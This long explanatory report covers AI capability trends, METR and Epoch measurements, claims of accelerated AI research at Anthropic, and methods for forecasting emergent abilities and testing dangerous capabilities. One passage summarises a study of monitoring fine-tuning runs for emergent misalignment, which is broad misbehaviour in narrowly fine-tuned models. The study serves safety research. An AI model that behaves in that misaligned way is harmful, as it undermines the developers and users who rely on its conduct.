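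The other main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Few models have results on all the same benchmarks, so the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models with results on several of them. The scale is arbitrary. Globaia explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only differences between scores are meaningful. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, above the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

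### The change in 2024

A trend can change in level, when the score moves up once and then rises at the old rate, or in slope, when it rises faster from then on. Only a change in level is a jump in AI Impacts' sense. A change in slope may look small at first, but its effect keeps growing.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for both kinds of change by fitting eight types of curve to the early part of each record and comparing how well they predicted the later part. For three of the four measures (the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined score on maths tests), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

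A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to September 2026, gives slopes of 6 points a year for the older kind of model and 14 for reasoning models. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the fitted line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the line for older ones, and the gap has widened since.

| | Points | Months of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
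| Change of level, September 2024 | 4.7 | 9 |
| Added by the steeper slope, to September 2026 | 15.6 | 29 |
| Total lead over the earlier trend | 20.2 | 38 |

The change of level therefore equaled about nine months of progress. The figure is slightly larger if we compare single models: o1-mini, one of the September releases, scored 6.6 points above the previous record, or about a year of progress at the earlier rate. Both figures are tiny compared with AI Impacts' hundred-year cases, although nine months is a long time in a field where companies release new models every few weeks. Over the next two years, most of the gain came from the slope.

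Estimates of how sharp the break was depend on the method. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale, and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon to October 2024. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the data well, so the speed-up may have been gradual. The cause is also unclear, because developers began using much more reinforcement learning and more computation when running models over the same few months.

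The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change in the trend. But the measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers can be scored automatically, so the speed-up may be much weaker in other kinds of work.

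### Did Anthropic speed up or catch up?

A second break has drawn more attention. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

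METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

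In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a simpler explanation in November 2026. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. If the whole industry had sped up twice, it would now be progressing at four times its original rate, and it isn't. So perhaps each company sped up once, and Anthropic did so later because it started large-scale reasoning training later.

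Epoch's published scores support the timing. A rough calculation from the first and last model in each period gives:

| Period | Models | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to February 2024 | Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | 11 |
| February to October 2024 | Claude 3 Opus to the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | The second Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 |
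| September 2025 to June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | 22 |

Anthropic's rate of progress hardly changed in 2024 and rose sharply after September 2025. Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor, but progress then slowed to about 9 points a year until September. If adopting reasoning training were enough to speed up progress, the rate should have risen in February. Reasoning training can explain the later rise only if Anthropic began it on a small scale and expanded it later in the year. That is plausible, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it.

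There are also signs that the industry has sped up again. The best score rose by about 14 points in the thirteen months after September 2024 and by about 24 in the next thirteen. METR found a speed-up of 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, which is less than Anthropic's figure but more than nostalgebraist's account would predict. Much of the apparent speed-up depends on recent releases, though. No model released between early June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5's 162.5, but the record then rose by more than 11 points by November. Epoch's trend, fitted before then, put the next record-setting model in early November at 168, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range.

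Even that comparison is slightly uncertain because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds new models and tests. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 153.99 in one version and 153.06 in a later one.

The way researchers now work gives independent support to the rival account, that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers get done. But code is only one input to research, and doubling it might not double progress if experiments have to wait for computers.

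A third possibility is faster growth in spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. A company that scales up faster than its rivals could overtake them even if the quality of its research stayed the same.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Progress could speed up through the first link, because models supply more labour, or through the last, because advances have become easier to make, as they did when reinforcement learning started to work well. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should become more confident that advances have become easier. A new abstraction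 in the models would belong to the last link.

### What a collapse in search cost would look like

None of these explanations requires a new abstraction, but an abstraction that reduced the computation needed for search by enough should visibly raise the time horizon. Suppose a task's length in human time is roughly proportional to the number of steps in its solution. In the earlier planning example with four choices per step, the computation blind search needs to plan 10 steps is enough to plan about 70 steps with one abstract level. A sevenfold rise in the horizon is 2.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the current pace and about a year and a half at the pace before 2025. The curve would step up once, when the new model is released, and then continue at its old slope.

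A hierarchy of abstractions that deepens as problems get longer would produce a different pattern. Under blind search with four choices per step, doubling the computation adds only half a step to the longest problem the program can solve. If the hierarchy makes the cost of search proportional to the problem's length, doubling the computation doubles that length. So if the available computation grows by a constant factor each year, the length of the longest solvable problem should grow linearly before the search cost collapses and exponentially afterward.

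METR's record shows no such switch. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the horizon much better than a straight line. Growth was already exponential before the reasoning models arrived, and only the rate changed in 2024. Models could still have useful abstractions without showing a switch, because they may have had them since before 2019, and in any case their training steers them away from blind search.

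Ordinary gains in reliability could produce the same exponential curve without any shortcut. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate every 3.6 months would therefore double the horizon every 3.6 months.

But accumulating errors can't be the full explanation. If mistakes were random, a model should succeed about half the time on each task near its horizon, and six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of those tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It seems to have had everything it needed for some tasks and to have lacked something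 essential for others. The missing part could be an abstraction, but it could just as easily be a fact about some piece of software.

The Epoch index shows no dramatic step, but this is only weak evidence against sudden learning inside the models, because averaging can hide such learning.

Long tasks may also become easier for AI because they can be divided into shorter ones. Cotra observes that several people couldn't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project divides fairly easily into pieces, and a year-long project nearly always does. In an extreme case, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out.

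This is planning in levels, with project documents in place of an abstract plan, and it could extend the horizon abruptly without any change to the model itself. Cotra doubts that it will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. As with planners, the saving depends on how much the pieces interact.

### The October 2026 mathematics results

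The best candidate for a recent jump is in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code.

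OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that day. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as the hardest problems in a large class. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction.

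Earlier models had achieved much less. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which every problem has a known solution. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao credited AI tools with solving one of Paul Erdős's open problems more or less on their own. The number of open problems solved by AI rose from a few to hundreds within nine months, far more than extrapolation would have predicted.

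Measuring the jump in years is harder, because nobody has published how many of the same 4,000 problems OpenAI's previous models would have solved with the same computation. A predecessor that could solve 1% of them would have produced about 40 results, but only if someone had run it on all of them. Releasing all the results on one day may also have made the progress look more sudden than it was.

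Open problems are also an unusual test, because a problem leaves the list as soon as a person or a model solves it. Each new model therefore starts near zero on a list that excludes everything earlier models solved, and all of its successes look new.

A moderate improvement could then greatly increase the number of problems solved. Suppose that the difficulty of the 4,000 problems follows a bell curve and that a model solves those below some level. Raising that level by one standard deviation, from the easiest 1% to the easiest 9%, would increase the number solved from about 40 to about 370. The improvement would be real and valuable, but the model could make it without discovering anything that makes mathematics easier in general.

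No public evidence ties these results to a new abstraction inside the model. Mathematicians may reuse the construction in the Unique Games proof as an abstraction, as they did logarithms, but that construction is the model's output. Finding out what changed inside the model to make it capable of such a proof would require saved copies from the training run, or at least a comparison between the new model and its predecessor on problems of different lengths. The use of a single prompt doesn't establish how much searching the model did either, since it can try many approaches before it writes an answer.

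The date also fits the way reinforcement learning moves to longer problems, with solutions to shorter problems providing the training signal for longer ones. Proofs suit that kind of training because a computer can check them. Epoch's combined maths score was already accelerating by April 2026, so the direction of the change was foreseeable, though the number was not.

### How forecasters did

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are the easiest to score because they concern a measured quantity. In January, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, and extrapolating the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

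Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

By November the measured figure had reached 27 hours, close to the January median and far below the March revision. The comparison isn't exact, because the new tasks are harder and more open-ended than those Cotra had in mind, and the year isn't over. A gain from 5 hours to 12 in under three months looked like a break from the trend, but later results have brought the year back near the original range. This suggests that one surprising model can easily move a forecast away from a trend that had been predicting well.

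After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model's strong result on agentic tasks was a single data point, and that it might reflect an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Caution about one data point was sensible, but Todd's view that AI wasn't speeding up progress much looks weaker now that METR has estimated that Anthropic's pace doubled and attributed most of the increase to AI, though METR's evidence on the cause is thin.

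The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected AI to speed up AI research step by step until it could do the work by itself. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group also called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up puts the world several months ahead of the scenario. That counts in the scenario's favour, since many readers had thought it far too fast. But it is a weak test of the scenario's timing, because the estimate covers only one company and has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also does not test the scenario's later steps.

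The writer Ramez Naam objects that horizons on benchmarks far exceed those seen in real work. METR gives reasons to expect this gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its human times reflect someone new to the problem rather than an employee who knows the code. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole work instead of running an automatic test.

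For its November update, METR tested models on some tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who correctly forecast a 27-hour horizon on software tasks could therefore still be far too optimistic about when a model will be able to choose a good research direction.

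## Forecasting when a capability will appear

Cotra's forecasts could be scored because they gave a number and a date. Researchers who present a measurement as a warning signal for a coming capability often give neither. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) argues that nobody had properly scored the published warning signals, and proposes rules for doing so.

### What a forecast has to state

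A forecaster has to define the event in advance, for example as a score above a fixed level at two consecutive checks. The level has to be absolute rather than relative to the run's other scores. Howe twice defined the event as reaching half of a run's highest score, and both times outliers made the definition useless.

A forecast also needs a date or an interval. If a forecaster claims 90% confidence, about 90% of the events should fall inside the intervals. The *lead time* is the time between the alarm and the event. A rule that raises the alarm at the moment of the event can correctly order a set of runs and still give no warning.

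*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests an alarm for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour in a model that developers have fine-tuned on narrow material. Among the 24 runs that had both an alarm and emergent misalignment, the alarm came before the misalignment began in 4, at the same step in 16 and after it in 4. The median lead was zero, so the method detects the problem but doesn't forecast it.

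Finally, a forecasting rule should be tested for its false-alarm rate, the share of runs without the capability that still trigger the alarm. If the capability appeared in every test run, a rule that always sounds the alarm at step one would look excellent. The rate matters most when events are rare. Suppose a developer monitors 100 capabilities during a training run and one of them appears. A false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about five false alarms, so even if the rule also detects the capability that appears, only about one alarm in six is correct.

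For forecasts across model sizes, the lead is measured in computation instead of time. It is how much more computation the target model uses than the largest model the forecast is based on.

### Success rates too small to notice

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts scores zero on an ordinary test, so a forecaster has nothing to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such low success rates with a method called PassUntil. The model attempts a problem until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and its score is the number of successes divided by attempts.

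The extrapolation uses the same arithmetic as Schaeffer and colleagues' critique of metrics. If the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power of the model's size N, the success rate is

exp(−c × N^(−α)),

where c and α are constants fitted to small models. For example, suppose a tenfold increase in size raises the success rate from 0.01% to 5%. The quantity c × N^(−α) has fallen from 9.2 to 3.0, or about threefold. Another tenfold increase should bring it down to about 1, for a success rate of 38%. With one attempt at each of 100 problems, the three models would score about 0, 5 and 38, which looks like a jump.

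Hu and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the success rate of one with 2.4 billion:

| Test | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series of models | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| Programming, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The abstract of the PassUntil paper reports an error of 0.05%, but that is the smallest of the four errors, and the largest is 19%. The target model was also only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model used for the fit. PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the small improvements it is meant to detect.

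On five of eight tasks that required picking up unnatural patterns from examples, success accelerated faster than the formula allows. The other three tasks had too few successes in the smallest models to tell. Hu and colleagues prove that a need for several correct steps can't explain the acceleration. By their measure, progress on multi-step tasks slows as models grow, because the hardest step increasingly limits overall success. They suggest instead that a model contains two mechanisms for the task and that the one that improves faster eventually dominates.

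A new abstraction could make extrapolation fail in this way. In the example below, a tenfold increase in size N halves c × N^(−α) for the old mechanism and divides it by six for the new one.

| Relative model size | Success with old mechanism | Success with new mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | practically 0 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 22% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 76% |

A forecaster with data from the two smallest models would predict 47% for the largest, but the new mechanism would raise it to 76%. More attempts wouldn't improve the forecast much, because only about one success in a thousand at the second size comes from the new mechanism. Hu and colleagues tested this idea but call their test superficial. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the accelerating curves better, but it also had more adjustable constants.

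*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to score a model more finely without having it attempt any problems. The method runs an expert's written solution through the model and records statistics at each token, such as how highly the model ranked the token the expert wrote. A model that can't find a solution by itself may still give high probability to the solution's crucial steps. These statistics forecast a model's accuracy later in the same training run, over an 18-fold increase in computation, with about half the error of existing methods. But it isn't obvious which statistic to use for a new capability. When the researchers ranked 18 finished models on six tests, none of their 80 statistics was the best for every test.

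### Helping the small models

Another way to get a usable score is to make the task easier. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models on examples of the task. With more examples, the ability appeared in weaker models. They measured the training loss at which it appeared for several amounts of data, then extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which it should appear without fine-tuning.

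The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks, using saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that still scored near chance. On all four, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which larger models began to improve. They could forecast this threshold from models trained with 4.3 times less computation on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K (a set of grade-school maths problems), 2.3 times less on a grammar test and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. OpenAI reported forecasting GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 times less computation, but only for abilities that its smaller models already had.

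A tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous. In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast that models like LLaMA 2 would start to solve problems from a hard programming benchmark once their loss fell another 0.15 nats. They estimated this would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), compared with 70 billion for the largest LLaMA 2 model. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats could make the estimated model size two or three times too large or too small. The forecast assumed unchanged training data, so models trained on other data can't test it.

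Nobody knows why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Snell and colleagues ask whether it speeds up a change inside the model, as the abstraction hypothesis requires, or only brings out an ability the model already has.

The most far-reaching successor uses hints instead of extra training. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give a model part of a worked solution, either the beginning or the whole text with some words masked. Showing the beginning shortens the problem, so the model has fewer steps to get right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves a 20-step problem in about 1% of attempts, but in about 11% if it starts halfway.

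A third kind of hint uses token scores from a stronger model that has been given the solution. At each token, these scores count H times as much as the small model's own, so H = 0 means no help. Accuracy rose smoothly with H and with model size, and one curve with six constants described both trends. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted that curve to small models at every level of help, then used it to predict a large model's accuracy at H = 0.

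The Delphi family of models were trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 arithmetic operations. A forecast based on the models with at most 10^20 operations came within 3 percentage points of the largest model's GSM8K score, 25.9%. The largest model used 1,000 times as many operations as the largest of those smaller models, which scored no more than about 2%. An ordinary extrapolation from the same models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and tests reported, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

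The ordinary method can fail badly when the small models all score near zero, because almost any curve fits their scores. Based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted a score of nearly 100% on a competition maths test for a model that scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 percentage points.

Van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their curve after seeing results for the whole Delphi family, including its largest model, so the forecast wasn't a blind test. Because training runs vary randomly, using one run at each size instead of three raised the average error for Delphi from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs a worked solution to every problem, which rules out problems that nobody can solve. The 1,000-fold result also required a stronger model, which a developer at the frontier may not have.

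### Loss thresholds and public models

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reported a loss threshold of about 2.2 for MMLU, C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese, regardless of model size. Developers can forecast training loss well, so if they knew the threshold, they could predict which planned model would cross it. But the paper concludes that nobody can find the threshold by extrapolating the scores of models that haven't reached it. Fine-tuning and hints are ways around this problem.

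The figure of 2.2 applies only to one mixture of training text, divided into tokens in one way. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure each model's loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of this text could change which of two training datasets appeared to produce better results on a question-answering test.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made forecasts without training models or using their loss. They collected benchmark scores for 77 public models and found that three combinations of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation. They used these combinations to forecast supposedly emergent abilities, fitting the curves to 47 weaker models and testing them on 30 stronger ones. They published their formulas in advance, and the forecasts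 held up on 20 models released later, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

The same method forecast how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent from the results of weaker models, but it also used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, which nobody could have had before OpenAI trained it. The result shows that scores on simpler tests can predict performance as an agent. To forecast that performance before training, a developer would first have to forecast the simpler scores, which rise steadily with computation within a family of models.

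*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) builds on this work but estimates the best performance that a given amount of computation can achieve, rather than the average. Models trained with similar amounts of computation can perform very differently after later-stage training, and the best of them matters more for safety than the typical one.

| Method | What it needs | What it forecasts | Tested lead |
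|---|---|---|---|
| PassUntil | Many attempts and an automatic check | Success rate | 1.6 times the parameters |
| Expert solutions | Written solutions | Accuracy later in the same run | 18 times the computation |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of the task | Loss at which the ability appears | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation |
| Hints | Worked solutions, sometimes a stronger model | Score | 1,000 times the computation |
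| Loss threshold | Models on both sides of the threshold | Which planned models will cross it | None |
| Public models | Scores on simpler tests | Score on another test | 20 later models |

### One forecast for each training run

A developer who is already training a model wants to know at which step an ability will arrive. For induction heads, the components that continue repeated patterns, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula that answers this before training starts. The heads form after about

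574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens, where B is the number of texts the model sees at each training step and C is the length of each text in tokens. With texts of 1,024 tokens, that is about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 and 410 million for batches of 512. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and size made no significant difference.

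The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. Howe tried to forecast how such runs would differ, using 30 two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language with identical settings but different random seeds. Induction counted as having appeared when a model had an advantage of at least 2 nats in predicting repeated text at two checks in a row. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

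Howe based the alarm on a *precursor*, an internal change that comes before the capability. The precursor was the formation of the earlier-layer head that links each token to the one before, and the alarm went off when that head's score reached 0.10. The alarms came in almost the same order as the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median alarm came 975 steps before its event, or about 15% of training.

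A rule based on training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened. Early signs of copying in the model's output didn't help predict when the jump would happen either, with a rank correlation of −0.03.

Howe used half of the runs to set an interval around the forecast, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested the interval on the other half. Howe then ran blind tests, publishing the rule before training the new models.

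| Test | What had changed | Events inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Only the seed | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 |

The intervals were 300 steps wide, about a sixth of the range over which the events fell, so the alarm added a lot of information. The coverage is somewhat uncertain because there were only 15 held-out events. If the true coverage were 82%, all 15 would still fall inside the interval about one time in twenty.

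### False alarms and a language built to mislead

To measure false alarms, Howe trained ten models on text without any repetition and five models with only one layer. These 15 models could never acquire induction, and none of them set off the alarm.

But the earlier head might form for some other reason. To test this, Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. In all ten runs with this language where induction couldn't form, the alarm still sounded, because the head was useful for something other than induction.

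The solution was to require both the earlier head and a slight improvement in copying. Howe had fixed this rule in advance too. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, and in ten runs where induction did form, it put the events in perfect order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Including other experiments, Howe reports no false alarms from the combined rule in 33 blocked runs, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

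The fixed lead of 975 steps failed when training slowed down. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But in 80 runs across all these settings, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the event. Howe therefore adopted a proportional rule, which predicts the event at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. In a third blind test, with a new learning rate, all five events fell within this range.

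The proportional rule is more robust but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which is nearly as wide as the range of steps at which the events occurred in the original 30 runs. Nobody has explained why the alarm comes 84% of the way to the event.

The precursor also appeared before the capability in Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, three families of public language models. In OLMo-2, the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens had the precursor but not the capability. The capability first appeared in the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, so the lead could have been anywhere from almost zero to 20 billion tokens.

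Howe states that none of this establishes that the method works for frontier models. The method needs a named capability and a known mechanism with an identifiable precursor, but most worrying capabilities have no known mechanism or precursor. It also needs repeated runs for calibration and blocked runs to measure false alarms, while a frontier developer typically has one run. Small blocked runs might be affordable, but changing the training method would require recalibration.

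### When nobody has found the abstraction

Without a known precursor, a monitor could look for any sign that a network is reorganising itself. Howe tried this on networks that grok. One detector gave 34,200 steps of warning in its first validation but failed a test on new runs. It raised false alarms and had mostly detected Howe's changes to the training, not the coming improvement.

Knowing which internal part to look for may not be enough to forecast a jump. In Howe's runs on modular arithmetic, no rule could keep false alarms at or below 5%. Some blocked runs contained the complete internal structure and showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before their jump. A monitor would therefore have to detect both the new abstraction and anything stopping the network from using it.

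What remains is forecasting from behaviour, and here it helps to separate which capability will appear, when, and how large the gain will be.

Forecasting which capability will appear requires a test for it, and the better methods also require examples of success. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) uses recordings of successful attempts by existing agents to rank base models by how well they are likely to perform as coding agents after further training. Across ten pairs of models, the rankings closely agreed with the eventual results. Such rankings help a developer decide which model to train further, but the method needs successful attempts to learn from, and there are none for a capability that no system or person has yet shown.

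When a capability appears depends partly on chance. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned a simple repetition task, while every model at the two largest sizes did. The successful runs learned it at widely varying times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Copying attention patterns from just after the jump into the network from just before it recovered most of the gain. This is good evidence about the cause, but the method can't forecast the jump because it requires a copy of the network that already has the ability.

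Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast based on model size should give both the chance that a run succeeds and the performance of successful runs. If 60% of runs succeed and score 70% while the others score zero, the average is 42%, which no single run would score. A developer planning one large run needs the two numbers separately.

Howe's alarm and Snell and colleagues' threshold forecast when an ability will start to appear, but not how good the model will become. Hints and PassUntil do forecast a score, on the assumption that larger models will keep relying on the same mechanism as small ones. For an abstraction that people already know, a developer could write it into the prompt, as in *RLAD*, and measure how much the score rises. This would give a rough estimate of the possible gain, but not of when it will appear. The estimate might be too high if the prompt gives away too much,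 or too low if the model can't yet use the abstraction.

When nobody has yet identified an abstraction, developers may be able to predict only the model's overall loss. If Michaud and colleagues are right that this loss adds up the effects of many separate skills, a developer can forecast it accurately without knowing which skill the model will learn next. The forecast would miss an abstraction that many tasks depend on, because learning it could greatly improve those tasks while barely changing the overall loss.

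## Warning signs in capability evaluations

If forecasts miss a new capability, developers have to find it by testing. They check whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system, and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. A model that fails every task can look safe even if it lacks only one part of a dangerous capability. When success takes several parts at once, a model that lacks one scores zero, just like a model that lacks them all. In the twelve-step planning example, the program failed with three of the four macros it needed and succeeded when it got the fourth.

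### What a score of zero leaves open

A score of zero can also mean that the testers gave the model too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.999^20, or about 98%. The testers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05.

| True success rate | Chance that 20 attempts all fail | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
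|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 30,000 |

A model that fails a task 20 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who kept trying would need about seven attempts on average to succeed.

A rare success is more dangerous when the user can recognise it. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is useful to anyone who can run a few thousand. The same success rate is much less useful for a recipe that the user can test only with a slow and expensive experiment.

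Even thousands of failed attempts are evidence only about a model's current ability. On DELTA's HAS puzzles, a model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, which implies an average success rate below about 0.02%. Further training raised that rate to nearly 100%.

### Signs that a model is close

Testers can look for rare successes by making many more attempts, as Hu and colleagues did with PassUntil, but they should spread the attempts across many problems. Suppose a model solves one of 100 problems in 10% of its attempts and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 0.1%, but 3,000 attempts at one problem chosen at random would probably all fail. Thirty attempts at each problem would have a 96% chance of producing at least one success.

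Rare successes can also be grading errors. If an automatic check wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, a model with no ability has a 26% chance of at least one apparent success in 3,000 attempts. An expert can read the few apparent successes and see whether they are real.

Partial credit measures how much of a task the model completes. It can rise steadily while the all-or-nothing score stays at zero, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. But different models can get the same partial score. Suppose a cyberattack has five stages and testers score each one separately. A model that completes each stage 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes the whole attack about 33% of the time. A model that always completes four stages and never the fifth also scores 80%, but learning the fifth stage would take its success rate on the whole attack from 0% to 100%. Testers can tell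 these models apart only by looking at the results for each stage. Partial credit can also stall, as it did on DELTA's PREPEND puzzles.

Success rates at different problem lengths also give warning. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, progress on one length led to progress on the next when the gap was small, so progress on ten-step problems may mean that fifteen-step problems are next. A test with only very short and very long problems would miss this. If a model solves long problems more often than its accuracy on short ones predicts, it may have learned a new abstraction. However, length is only a rough guide to difficulty, as GPT-5's uneven results on tasks near its time horizon showed.

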